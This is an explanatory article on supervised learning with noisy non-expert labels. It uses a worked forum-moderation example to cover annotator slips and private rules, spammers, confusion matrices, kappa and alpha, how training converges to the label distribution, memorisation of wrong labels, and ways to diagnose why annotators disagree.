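# Learning from noisy non-expert labels: unreliable annotators, conflicting guidelines and the methods that correct for them

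## Labels, annotators and the ways a label can be wrong

Supervised learning is the branch of machine learning in which a model learns from examples that already carry an answer, called a label. A photograph might be labelled "cat" and a comment "abusive", and after enough examples the model can label new photographs and comments by itself. Most labels come from people with no special training in the subject, such as crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (a website that pays small sums for small tasks), and a growing share come from language models. The person or model that assigns a label is an annotator, the thing to label is an item, and the written rules for labelling are the guidelines.

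*Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) reports that ImageNet, the photo collection behind much of the progress in computer vision, has about 14 million annotations from roughly 25,000 Mechanical Turk workers. That is too many for experts to check, and errors in such labels are common. *dopanim* (Herde, Huseljic and colleagues, 2024) compared eight datasets that include both people's labels and a reference label, meaning the answer settled on by experts or some other trusted check. The share of labels that matched the reference ranged from 56% for music genres to 95% for small pictures of everyday objects and animals. Researchers call these mismatches noise, which is slightly misleading because the word suggests random errors, and many labelling errors are not random.

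### What training does with a label

A classifier takes in an item and outputs a probability for each class, and the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a model reads a forum comment and outputs 0.30 for "violates" and 0.70 for "allowed", and the label on file is "violates". Training needs a number for how bad that output was. The usual choice is cross-entropy loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the label:

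loss = −ln p(given label)

Here the loss is −ln 0.30, or 1.20. The training algorithm then shifts the model's parameters slightly to lower the loss, so next time the output for "violates" might be 0.35 and the loss 1.05. It does this repeatedly for every item in the dataset.

The loss rises steeply as the model's probability for the given label falls. It is 0.05 at a probability of 0.95, 0.69 at 0.50 and 3.00 at 0.05. The formula is the same whether the label is right or wrong. If the model correctly puts 0.95 on "allowed" and the annotator hits "violates" by accident, the loss is 3.00, nearly sixty times what the correct label would have produced.

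The same formula works when the target is a soft label, which is a probability distribution over the classes instead of a single class. If two of three annotators chose "violates" and one chose "allowed", the target can be 2/3 and 1/3, and the loss becomes −(2/3) ln p(violates) − (1/3) ln p(allowed).

### A forum with a gap in its rules

Suppose the owners of a web forum want a model to flag abusive comments. Three annotators, Anna, Ben and Carol, mark comments "violates" or "allowed". Their only guideline is that a comment violates if it insults another person. Then somebody posts, "He called me a pathetic liar and the moderators did nothing."

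That comment contains an insult, but the person who wrote it is the target. The guidelines do not mention quoted insults, so the annotators have to decide for themselves how to label them. Anna marks every comment that contains an insult. Ben marks only those where the writer is insulting someone. Carol interprets the rule as Ben does, but she works fast and sometimes hits the wrong button.

Real guidelines have this gap too. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, give almost the same example, in which a ban on "offensive language" leaves unclear whether quoting it to teach people about it breaks the rule. Philosophers call this the difference between using words and mentioning them. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, examined 1,826 pairs of a hateful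 or false statement and a reply arguing against it. On average, the reply repeated a run of more than three words from the statement. An annotator who judges by the words alone will mark many of those replies as abuse.

### Slips, private rules and spam

Carol's wrong clicks are slips, meaning accidents that she would not repeat systematically. Anna and Ben each have a private rule, which is the rule an annotator actually follows, whatever the guidelines were supposed to mean. A slip and a private rule look identical in a spreadsheet of labels, because each appears as one cell that differs from its neighbours.

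Showing the same item to the same person twice can, in principle, separate an annotator's consistent errors from random ones. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) splits the error in a label into a sum, ε = β + ρ + σ. The term β is error from the item's difficulty or ambiguity, ρ is error from the annotator that stays the same between sessions, and σ is error that changes each time, from causes such as tiredness or distraction. In the paper's example, people check factual claims. When asked twice whether vitamin D deficiency can raise the risk of fractures, one annotator answers "true" both times and another, who lacks the medical knowledge, answers "false" both times, which illustrates ρ. When asked twice whether Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is, the second annotator gets it right once and wrong once, which illustrates σ.

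Anna would mark the "pathetic liar" comment "violates" on Monday and again on Friday. Her consistency shows that she has a rule, but not that the rule is wrong. Unlike in the vitamin D question, no fact about the world settles whether a quoted insult counts. Her consistency also means that a model trained on enough of her labels will learn her rule. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of work on annotator disagreement, separates systematic from random variation because systematic variation is structure a model can learn.

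Some annotators assign labels without reading the items. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), a study of opinion on Reddit, hired Mechanical Turk workers to mark posts as for Brexit, against it or neither. Agreement in the first two batches was lower than the researchers expected, and they found that several of the most productive workers were not reading the posts. Some clicked at random and others applied a fixed strategy to finish faster. High approval ratings do not screen such workers out, because many employers on the platform avoid rejecting bad work for fear of bad reviews.

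How common this is depends on where researchers draw the line, and they draw it in different places. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) found only two usable public datasets that kept the spammers' answers. In one, 19 of 123 annotators had failed the quality checks; in the other, 40 of 207 had. The overall pattern of answers from most of these people looked just like everyone else's. The minority who stood out gave much the same answer every time, which doesn't fit the picture of a spammer as someone who clicks at random. On a forum where nine comments in ten are fine, an annotator who always clicks "allowed" without reading will be right 90% of the time.

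### What the error depends on

Methods for dealing with label noise start from an assumption about what makes an error more or less likely. Mathematically, these assumptions all describe the probability of the assigned label given the true label.

The simplest assumption is symmetric noise. Every label has the same chance δ of being wrong, and a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other classes. Class-conditional noise relaxes this a little and lets the chance of error depend on the true class. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, write it as

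P(given label | item, true label) = P(given label | true label)

In other words, once the true class is known, the particular item doesn't affect the chance of a wrong label. On the forum, this would hold if a hurried annotator missed 20% of violating comments at random.

Which items get wrong labels is usually not a matter of luck. Under instance-dependent noise, the chance of a wrong label depends on the item itself, so it can differ considerably between two comments of the same true class. Suppose the forum's owners decide that quoted insults are fine. Annotators will then almost never mislabel a comment about gardening but will often mislabel one that quotes an insult, although the true class of both is "allowed". Islam and colleagues produce this kind of noise on purpose by degrading pictures. As they lower the contrast in a photo of a dog, the fur and snout disappear, leaving a silhouette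 that could well be a black cat.

*Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data* (2025) compared the two kinds of noise over many runs of the labelling process and found that class-dependent noise spread evenly over the items of a class, while instance-dependent noise repeatedly affected the same items. Asking five more people to label a quoted insult may therefore only repeat the original mistake.

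With annotator-dependent noise, the chance of a wrong label also depends on who is labelling, so it differs between Anna and Ben even on the same comment. *Rethinking Noisy Label Models* (2021) treats this as the general case, with one error process per labeller, and ordinary instance-dependent noise as the special case with only one labeller. The general model is harder to fit because there is more to estimate and each annotator supplies only part of the data.

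### Reading a confusion matrix

A confusion matrix sets out an annotator's errors class by class. Each row is a true class, each column is a label the annotator might give, and each row adds up to 1. Here is an invented one for Carol:

| True class | Carol marks "violates" | Carol marks "allowed" |
|---|---|---|
| Violates | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Allowed | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The top row shows that when a comment violates the rules, Carol marks it "violates" 80% of the time and lets it through 20% of the time. The bottom row shows that when a comment is fine, she wrongly flags it 5% of the time and leaves it alone 95% of the time. A perfect annotator's matrix has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. Ibrahim and colleagues, among others, put the true classes in the columns, so the layout is worth checking before copying a formula.

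Carol's 5% error rate on allowed comments makes many of her flags wrong when violations are rare. If 100 of 1,000 comments violate, she correctly flags 80 of them and wrongly flags 45 of the other 900. So 45 of her 125 flags, or 36%, are wrong, even though 93.5% of all her labels are right. The spammer who always clicks "allowed" is right 90% of the time, but both rows of the spammer's matrix read 0 and 1. Identical rows mean that the label carries no information about the comment. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) rules out such annotators in two-class problems by requiring the two error rates to add up to less than 1. Carol's add up to 0.25 and the spammer's to exactly 1.

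When nobody recorded who gave which label, a single matrix, usually called the noise matrix, describes the whole dataset. Estimating either this matrix or one for each annotator requires reference labels or a method that works without them. The rows also depend on whether quoted insults are allowed, which the guidelines left open. The same labels from Anna and Ben can therefore give different matrices. If quoted insults are allowed, Anna's matrix has too many false flags and Ben's is fine. If they count as violations, Anna's matrix is fine and Ben misses many violations.

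### Raw agreement, kappa and alpha

Most projects have no reference labels for most items, so they measure whether annotators agree with one another. Raw agreement is the share of items on which two annotators gave the same label. Say two annotators label the same 200 comments:

| | Second marks "violates" | Second marks "allowed" |
|---|---|---|
| First marks "violates" | 5 | 15 |
| First marks "allowed" | 15 | 165 |

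They agree on 170 of 200 comments, or 85%, which sounds respectable. But each of them marks only 10% of comments as violating, and two people who did that at random, without reading a word, would agree most of the time as well. They would both say "violates" on 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of comments and both say "allowed" on 0.90 × 0.90 = 81%, which makes 82% in all. Cohen's kappa measures how far the real agreement gets beyond that level, as a share of the distance it could have gone. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, gives the standard formula, which in words is

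kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

So kappa is (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If each annotator had marked half the comments as violating, chance agreement would have been 0.50, and the same 85% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.70.

Kappa can be misleadingly low when one label is rare, so *ClimateCheck 2026* (2026), which labels false narratives about climate change, also reports positive agreement. This is twice the number of items both annotators marked, divided by the total number of marks they made. Of the 35 forum comments that at least one annotator flagged, only five were flagged by both. That makes 40 flags in total and a positive agreement of 10 out of 40, or 25%. The annotators hardly agree on the comments that matter to the forum, so the low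 kappa of 0.17 is about right.

A more extreme case is *BanTMedQA* (2026), a set of medical questions in Bangla. Two raters each approved 95% of the entries they checked and agreed on 90.4% of them, yet kappa was −0.011. *BanTMedQA* attributes this to a known paradox of kappa and reports a different coefficient, Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to lopsided labels and gives 0.894 for the same ratings. Both coefficients are calculated correctly, but the percentages imply that both raters rejected the same entry only about twice in a thousand, roughly what chance would produce. If the second rater is there to confirm the first one's rejections, kappa is the better measure. The project kept only entries that both raters approved, so their disagreements reduced the amount of data but did not let bad entries in.

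Cohen's kappa only handles two annotators who have labelled the same items, which is rare in crowd labelling. The forum has three annotators, and each might see only some of the comments. Krippendorff's alpha is the usual choice for many annotators and missing labels, and it can also treat small disagreements on a rating scale as less serious than large ones. Alpha is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. The calculation leaves out comments with only one label, because there is nothing to compare them with.

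For the 200 comments above, alpha is also about 0.17. The two measures are not quite equivalent for two annotators with complete labels, although James describes them that way. Kappa estimates chance agreement from each annotator's own label frequencies, while alpha uses the pooled frequencies of all annotators. If Anna consistently flags far more comments than Ben, that difference lowers alpha more than kappa. A private rule often produces this kind of difference, which is an argument for using alpha even with two annotators.

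### What agreement leaves open

If all three of the forum's annotators had worked by Anna's rule, kappa would have been close to 1, and the model would have learned to flag people for reporting that someone had insulted them. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) argue in *Data Annotation as Measurement* that annotators can agree while all misreading the concept in the same way. They interviewed ten researchers who had worked on labelling projects. Several knew that high agreement does not imply correct labels, but most of those who managed projects aimed for high agreement anyway because outsiders expect to see it.

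*How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026), a dataset of scientific citations that misrepresent their sources, includes a small check of whether labels that two annotators agree on are correct. The annotators labelled 15 citations with a kappa of 0.763, and an expert confirmed 83.3% of the labels they agreed on, so some labels that two people had independently chosen were wrong. In another part of the dataset, with 49 citations, kappa was lower, at 0.634, but the expert confirmed every agreed label. With samples this small, the difference may come down to a couple of citations, so it means little that the part with the lower kappa had the higher confirmation rate.

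Low agreement is also easy to misread, because it does not always mean that the annotators were careless. In *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset about toxic comments in their context, annotators gave exactly the same answers on between 34% and 82% of comments, depending on the question. The researchers then had them review their disagreements. Many of the differing answers were compatible, and each annotator accepted the other's as equally correct. Counting those as agreement and fixing the plain errors raised agreement to at least 72% on every question. Most of the remaining disagreements were subjective, and the annotators usually granted that the other person's reading of the comment was valid.

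Treating all of that as carelessness harms the annotators as well as the data. Harvey and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, who found managers responding to widespread low agreement by rejecting many annotators' work and refusing to pay them. On the forum, that would mean refusing to pay Anna or Ben over a question the guidelines didn't cover, and their replacements would have to guess too.

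## What inconsistent labels do to a trained model

If the forum's owners train a model on these labels anyway, nearly identical comments will have opposite labels, because Anna flags quoted insults while Ben and Carol let them through. A model that treats those comments alike can't fit all the labels. With enough data, its prediction settles between the two labels, at a value we can find with a short calculation.

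### What cross-entropy converges to

Take all the comments that quote an insult, and suppose the model can't tell one from another. Let q be the share of their labels that read "violates", and p the probability of "violates" that the model outputs for them. A share q of the labels cost −ln p each and the rest cost −ln(1 − p) each, so the average loss is

L(p) = −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

The slope of L is −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is zero only at p = q. The loss is lowest there, where the model's probability equals the share of "violates" labels. With q at 0.37, the loss is 0.66 at p = 0.37, 0.69 at p = 0.50 and 1.14 at p = 0.05. A confident "allowed" agrees with most of the labels but has a much higher loss than the two less confident predictions. With more than two classes, the whole output distribution converges to the label distribution in the same way.

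When several people label, q is an average over them:

q(y | x) = Σⱼ wⱼ(x) qⱼ(y | x)

Here qⱼ(y | x) is how often annotator j gives label y to comments like x, and wⱼ(x) is the share of the labels on such comments that came from j. An annotator who labels twice as many quoted insults as another therefore has twice the influence on how the model treats them.

Class-conditional noise gives each qⱼ a simple form. *Learning Confident Classifiers in the Presence of Label Noise* (2023) describes an annotator's labels as a mixture: the label distribution for each true class, weighted by how probable that class is. For a dataset with a single noise matrix T, this becomes

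q(x) = Tᵀ p*(x)

where p*(x) is the true class distribution and Tᵀ is T with its rows and columns swapped. The swap is there because each row of T belongs to a true class, while the chance of seeing a particular label is a sum down a column. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) builds a correction on this fact, starting from the observation that a network trained without one becomes a predictor of the noisy labels. More labels don't remove the problem. As *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* (2026) explains, the training loss then converges to the expected loss on noisy labels, which is a biased estimate of the loss on true ones.

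For two classes, the formula reduces to a + (b − a)m, as in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026). Here m is the true probability of a violation, a is the rate at which the annotator flags allowed comments, and b is the rate at which they catch violations. Carol's confusion matrix had a = 0.05 and b = 0.80. If 60% of comments of some ambiguous kind are violations, a model trained on her labels alone outputs 0.05 + 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.50 for them. With a cut-off of 0.5, it would miss every comment whose true probability of violation is between 0.5 and 0.6. The effective cut-off rises because Carol misses violations more often than she flags allowed comments. If the two error rates were equal, it would stay at 0.5.

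### The forum's model

To separate the effect of slips from that of private rules, suppose all three annotators press the wrong button 10% of the time. Ben and Carol mean to allow quoted insults, so each marks 10% of them "violates". Anna means to flag them, so she marks 90%. If the three supply equal numbers of labels, the model's predicted probability of "violates" for quoted insults converges to (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.9)/3, or 0.37. If Anna supplies 60% of the labels on quoted insults, it converges to 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 0.58.

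| Comment | Probability of "violates" without slips | With 10% slips | Flagged at 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| About gardening | 0 | 0.10 | No |
| Plain insult | 1 | 0.90 | Yes |
| Quoted insult, equal shares | 0.33 | 0.37 | No |
| Quoted insult, Anna supplies 60% | 0.60 | 0.58 | Yes |

The slips pull every probability towards 0.5 but carry none of them across it. What decides the fate of quoted insults is whether Anna's share of the labels is above or below half. Below half, the model never flags them, and above half it always does. Nobody at the forum chose that share. It depends on who had a free weekend. Real projects can be very lopsided: in CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions written by crowd workers, five of the 132 workers wrote about 70% of the questions, according to figures in Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*

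Slips still do some damage because they lower the model's scores. A forum that automatically deletes comments scoring above 0.95 would delete nothing, because plain insults only reach 0.90. Checking the model against more labels from the same people would not reveal the problem, since 90% of their labels for these insults would also be "violates". The model would look well calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often it is right, even though it is underconfident.

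Collecting more labels makes the model's behaviour more consistent but not more correct. If Anna supplies 60% of the labels overall and only 100 labels are on quoted insults, there is roughly a one-in-twenty chance that "violates" ends up in the minority. With 10,000 labels that chance is practically zero, and the model follows Anna's rule every time. *Label Noise* (2024) proves a result for a more extreme case, in which an item's given label is always class 1 but its true class is drawn at random from K possibilities. However many labels a learning algorithm sees for that item, it can only guess the true class, and it will be wrong with probability (K − 1)/K. Similarly, the labels on quoted insults provide information about Anna, Ben and Carol but not about what the owners want.

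The clash would barely change a noise matrix for the whole dataset. Suppose the owners eventually decide to allow quoted insults, which make up 5% of allowed comments. If Anna supplies 60% of the labels on them, the false-flag rate over all allowed comments is 0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.58, or about 12%, compared with 10% from slips alone. The matrix formula predicts an output of 0.12 for a quoted insult, but the model's real output is 0.58. The formula fails because the noise depends on the item, and the matrix averages over items.

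### Memorising individual comments

All of this assumes that the model treats similar comments alike, but a large network can often fit every label in a finite dataset, including the annotators' slips.

The loss formula explains why a network can learn the majority label first and memorise wrong labels later. Under cross-entropy, each label pulls on the score that the model converts into a probability, with a strength of 1 minus the probability the model currently gives that label. Imagine ten plain insults, nine marked "violates" and one marked "allowed" by accident. At the start the model gives both labels a probability of 0.5, so all ten pull equally hard and the nine outweigh the one. Once the model gives "violates" a probability of 0.9, the nine pull with a strength of 0.1 each, and their total of 0.9 is balanced by the 0.9 from the wrong label. A model that has to treat the ten comments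 alike stops there. A large network can lower the loss further by memorising the mislabelled comment, which means linking the wrong label to something peculiar to that comment, perhaps a typo.

*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) proves that training goes through these two stages in a simplified setting. Each artificial training item has a signal that reveals its true class and a patch of random numbers unique to that item. Some labels in each of the two classes are flipped at random. In the first stage, a two-layer network learns the signal and assigns every training item to its true class, including the mislabelled ones. In the second stage, the correctly labelled items have less influence on training, and the network starts using the random patches to reproduce many of the wrong labels. Once the loss has converged, test error is at least half the smaller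 of the two classes' flip rates. This bound relies on test items that reuse random patches from training, which represent misleading backgrounds that appear in both sets.

The paper also describes a standard image network trained on photographs of aeroplanes and cars, with 20% of the labels flipped. Early in training, the pixels that mattered most to its predictions traced wings and car outlines, but later they were scattered over the background. This order is why stopping training early, or filtering out high-loss items, can help against random errors.

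*Reason to Rote* (Du, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) found the same order in small transformers, the kind of network behind language models. The models were trained on four-digit addition with 5% of the answers wrong. By step 4,000, they correctly answered nearly all the mislabelled problems, although they had been shown only wrong answers to them. After step 5,000, they began switching to those wrong answers. At the end of training they still got nearly all new problems right, so memorising a few random errors can be almost harmless.

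Networks don't always learn in two stages, fitting the right labels first and the wrong ones later. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained two-layer networks on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. These networks fitted the wrong labels slightly before the right ones, and so did a three-layer network on handwritten digits. Liu and Lu connect this with full-batch training, in which every update uses the whole dataset. That can't be the entire explanation, because the two-stage proof also assumes full-batch training. The task or the network must matter too, so it would be unwise to rely on the two stages without checking that they occur.

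### Errors that a model can learn

The experiments so far used randomly flipped labels. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) used labels from Mechanical Turk workers for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and compared the workers' mistakes with artificial flips drawn from the same noise matrix. Networks overfitted the human errors more readily, which the paper attributes to people mislabelling misleading or ambiguous pictures.

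In *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise*, Lim, Larson and Leach (2024) examined how networks learn these errors. They estimated the chance that a network predicts an image's given label with and without that image in its training data. A large gap between the two means that the network has memorised the label. They trained 1,500 networks, each without a random 30% of the images under study. For many of the human errors, the chance was above 0.6 in both cases, so the networks had learned the wrong label from other images. This was true of far fewer artificial errors, which the networks often failed to learn at all. The learnable errors came in tight clusters of similar pictures, such as deer that workers often labelled "horse", some of which look more like moose. In this dataset, accuracy was up to 6% lower with human errors than with artificial errors that had the same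 matrix.

Anna's labels on quoted insults would have the same effect as those deer. If one were missing, the model would still learn her rule from the rest. If she supplies 60% of the labels, hers look like the clean ones. At an output of 0.58, her "violates" label has a loss of 0.54 and Ben's and Carol's "allowed" label has a loss of 0.87, so a filter that discards high-loss labels would remove theirs first.

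### What happens inside the network

A network converts each item into a series of lists of numbers, called hidden representations or features, and its last layer converts the final list into class scores. If label noise damages only the last layer, the forum could retrain that layer on a small set of carefully checked labels and keep the rest of the network.

Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, compared the features of networks trained with and without random label errors. They used a network with one hidden layer on 4,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, and a convolutional network with four stages on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. Their measure, information imbalance, tests whether items that are neighbours in one set of features are also neighbours in another:

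Δ(A → B) ≈ (2/N) × (average rank in B of each item's nearest neighbour in A)

The imbalance compares two sets of features, A and B, for the same 2,000 test images. If an image's nearest neighbour in A is on average about the 20th nearest in B, the imbalance is 0.02, and B preserves most of A's information about which images are alike. If the two sets are unrelated, the average rank is about 1,000 and the imbalance is about 1. The imbalance from A to B can differ from the imbalance from B to A, so comparing them also shows which set is more informative.

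As the networks grew, the imbalance between clean-trained and noise-trained hidden features fell towards zero. But even in large networks, two training runs on the same noisy labels gave different scores just before the output, and the gap grew with the amount of noise. In the convolutional network, the damage appeared only in these scores. Surprisingly, a little noise made the hidden features of small networks slightly more informative.

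This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to retrain only the last layer, but the features may survive partly because they needed little training. Umar and colleagues suggest that the features of very wide networks come to resemble those of a network with random, untrained weights. Enough of those features can already support a decent classifier. When every label was random, the trained features ended up worse than untrained ones. Both networks were simple by current standards.

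The addition models show a similar division. Du and colleagues read a predicted answer from each layer on mislabelled problems. One layer before the end, the first digit matched the correct sum about 50% of the time and the memorised wrong answer about 10% of the time. At the final layer, these figures were roughly 0% and 100%. Liu and Lu found the correct rule inside their networks even when 80% of the training labels were wrong. They recovered near-perfect accuracy by keeping only the strongest frequency in each neuron's weights, but they knew to look for frequencies because mathematicians had already worked out what a good solution to this task looks like.

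An annotator's private rule is a pattern, so a network may build its features around it, though nothing above settles whether this happens. A network can only fit random label flips item by item, because they follow no pattern.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Does a Neural Network's Architecture Impact Its Robustness to Noisy Labels?*, added a pink pixel to each CIFAR-10 picture and made the pixel's position the true class. For the wrong labels they used either a random class or the object in the picture. They trained networks with DivideMix, a method designed for noisy labels, and then fitted a simple classifier to the hidden features using a small set of clean labels. When 80% of the pictures had random labels, a convolutional network's features gave 100% accuracy. When 75% were labelled with the object, accuracy fell to 15%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. Convolutional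 networks are good at recognising objects, and this one had learned to do that instead of locating the pixel. The features of a plainer network, which is worse at recognising objects, still gave 100%.

The competing rule did this much harm only when it supplied most of the labels. When it supplied half, the convolutional network's features still gave almost perfect accuracy. Random noise at 80%, unlike the competing rule at 75%, left the true class as the most common label, at about 28% against 8% for each of the others.

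On the forum, a model needs only a feature for insulting words to apply Anna's rule, but it also needs one for who is making the insult to apply Ben's. If nearly all the labels on quoted insults came from Anna, training would do little to build the second feature, and retraining the last layer might not be enough to switch the model to Ben's rule. A pretrained language model may already have the second feature, which would make the switch easier.

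### Learning who the annotator was

The weights wⱼ(x) depend on the item, so the model can also learn an annotator's private rule for the topics she labels most. Suppose Anna works nights, when the gaming threads are busy, and so supplies most of the labels on quoted insults about games. The model has no record of who labelled what, but it can use the topic as a substitute, so it learns to flag quoted insults about games and allow them elsewhere.

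Geva and colleagues tested for this kind of effect with BERT, an early language model, on three datasets whose annotators had written the items themselves. Adding the annotator's ID to each item raised accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA rose from 53.6% to 55.3%, but that gain could have been due to chance. BERT could also identify an item's writer from the text alone. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was between 0.76 and 0.91 for the five most productive CommonsenseQA annotators but stayed below 0.5 on MNLI.

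Geva and colleagues then tested BERT on annotators it had never seen. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random split of the same size for all five groups of new annotators. Results on the other two datasets were mixed. Some annotators might write harder questions, so to test this the team moved a small portion of each top annotator's items into training. Accuracy on the rest rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, which suggests that BERT had been unfamiliar with the annotators' habits rather than lacking the knowledge to answer. On MNLI, which is far larger and less dominated by a few annotators, accuracy hardly changed. *What Gives the Answer Away?* (2020) later found that pretrained models also did worse on questions about videos when the questions came from an unseen annotator.

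Annotators who only click "violates" or "allowed" don't leave traces of themselves in the text, as people who write items do. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) gives better evidence about such annotators. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B, a small open language model, on 147,297 ratings of qualities such as politeness and offensiveness from 2,614 annotators. The model predicted individual ratings much better when given an ID for each annotator than from the text alone. Age, gender, race and education helped less, and mainly for people whose combination of the four was unique, so the model was in effect using the profile as an ID. Neither IDs nor profiles helped noticeably for annotators the model had never seen, which shows that it had learned how particular people rate but almost nothing about how groups do.

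Telling annotators apart reliably takes many labels from each. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) used a classifier to identify which of four annotators had given a label and a short written explanation. It was right 57% of the time from a single example, against 25% for guessing, and 96% of the time from the average of 50 examples. Much of this accuracy presumably comes from writing style, although the four annotators also used the labels in different proportions.

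Some habits are common to all annotators on a project. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (2022) examined datasets whose instructions included example questions, and found that workers had copied the patterns in those examples. The smaller models it trained averaged 56.4 on test items with the patterns and 52.4 on items without them. For larger models the gap was 1.4 points, and on some datasets they scored higher on the items without the patterns. Testing on new annotators would not reveal such a habit, because they would have read the same instructions.

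## Finding out why annotators disagree

Before the forum's owners correct any labels, they need to know why Anna, Ben and Carol disagree, because different causes need different fixes. The gap in the guidelines needs a new rule about quoted insults rather than more training for Anna, and that rule would not stop Carol from hitting the wrong button.

### Four causes

Some annotators misunderstand the task or carry it out badly. Oesterling and colleagues call these operational failures. Carol's wrong clicks are one example, and the labels of someone who thought the job was to flag off-topic comments would be another. The remedies are training, feedback and quality control.

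Other annotators try to follow the guidelines but disagree because the guidelines allow more than one reading. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of a text that begins "Berlin decided". "Berlin" stands for a government here, so one annotator may label it a location and another an organisation. More practice won't resolve the disagreement; somebody has to add the missing rule to the guidelines.

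Annotators sometimes disagree because the item doesn't contain enough information to label it. "Nice work, genius" may be praise or an insult, and nobody can tell which without the rest of the thread. Harvey and colleagues call this impossibility and suggest reprocessing or filtering the data. The forum could show annotators the preceding comments, or drop the ambiguous one from the dataset.

Two annotators may also read the rule and the comment the same way but disagree about what counts as harm. According to *Beyond Consensus*, a 2023 study by Sandri and colleagues found that subjectivity was the main cause of disagreement about offensive language. Harvey and colleagues recommend better instructions for such disagreements, while Oesterling and colleagues recommend deliberating about how to accommodate the different views. Instructions can get everyone to apply the same standard only after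 someone has chosen it.

The causes of disagreement overlap. *In Search of Ambiguity* (2021) treats ambiguity as an interaction between the item and the guidelines. For example, a rule such as "allow the comment if its tone is unclear" would determine the label for "Nice work, genius" even though the writer's meaning would remain unclear.

### Asking the same person twice

A cheap first check is to put some old comments back into an annotator's queue. Suppose one annotator marks a certain kind of comment "violates" with probability a, and another does so with probability b. If each labelling is independent of the last, then

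first annotator's agreement with themselves = a² + (1 − a)²

agreement between the two = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

The average of the two annotators' self-agreement minus the agreement between them equals (a − b)². This gap therefore measures how much their rules differ, regardless of their careless mistakes.

Suppose Anna's rule counts quoted insults as violations, Ben's doesn't, and each annotator slips 10% of the time. Anna then marks quoted insults "violates" 90% of the time and Ben 10% of the time. Each gives the same answer twice 82% of the time, but they agree with each other only 18% of the time. The gap between these agreement rates is 0.64, which is the square of the 0.8 difference between how often Anna and Ben answer "violates". Ben and Carol agree with each other 82% of the time, as often as each agrees with their own earlier answers, so there is no sign that they follow different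 rules.

Researchers rarely check whether annotators agree with themselves. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, found only 56 papers that reported this among more than 80,000 in the main archive of language-processing research. They then had crowd workers label 50 items from each of four tasks, and label them again two weeks later, when they would be less likely to remember their first answers. The 16 workers who finished gave the same answer 74.2% of the time, while pairs of workers agreed 66.7% of the time. By the reasoning above, only the 7.5-point gap reflects differences between people. The researchers had deliberately picked items that earlier annotators disagreed about, so both kinds of agreement would probably be higher on ordinary items.

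In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two texts were on a five-point scale. When they saw the same pair again in reverse order, no rating changed by more than one point, yet Krippendorff's alpha between annotators was only 0.37 for overall similarity. The disagreement seems to come more from annotators applying different personal criteria than from carelessness, although a one-point tolerance is lenient on a five-point scale.

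Abercrombie and colleagues proposed looking at agreement between annotators together with each annotator's own consistency. Annotators who are consistent but disagree with each other probably have different perspectives. If annotators disagree and are also inconsistent, the item is probably ambiguous or difficult, or the work is poor. The team's test didn't support this. Two researchers sorted items into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward, and their agreement with each other ranged from a kappa of 0.02 to 0.47 depending on the task. Even after they had settled their differences, the categories didn't predict agreement between annotators or individual consistency.

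Low self-consistency doesn't prove carelessness either. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, had an expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label each segment's role in the story, then do it again weeks or months later. The expert had invented the labels, but kappa between attempts was only 0.17 to 0.29 for the labels. The segment boundaries were much more stable, at 0.47 to 0.73. The study tested only one person, but unfamiliarity with the rules is unlikely to explain the result.

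Repeats also have an advantage over expert checks when there is no clear right answer. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) analyses this mathematically for people who choose the better of two answers from a language model. Its bounds on the estimation error favour repeats when the two answers are too close for a clear preference and diligent annotators reliably make the same choice again. But an annotator who consistently applies the wrong rule will pass a repeat check.

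### Comparing error patterns

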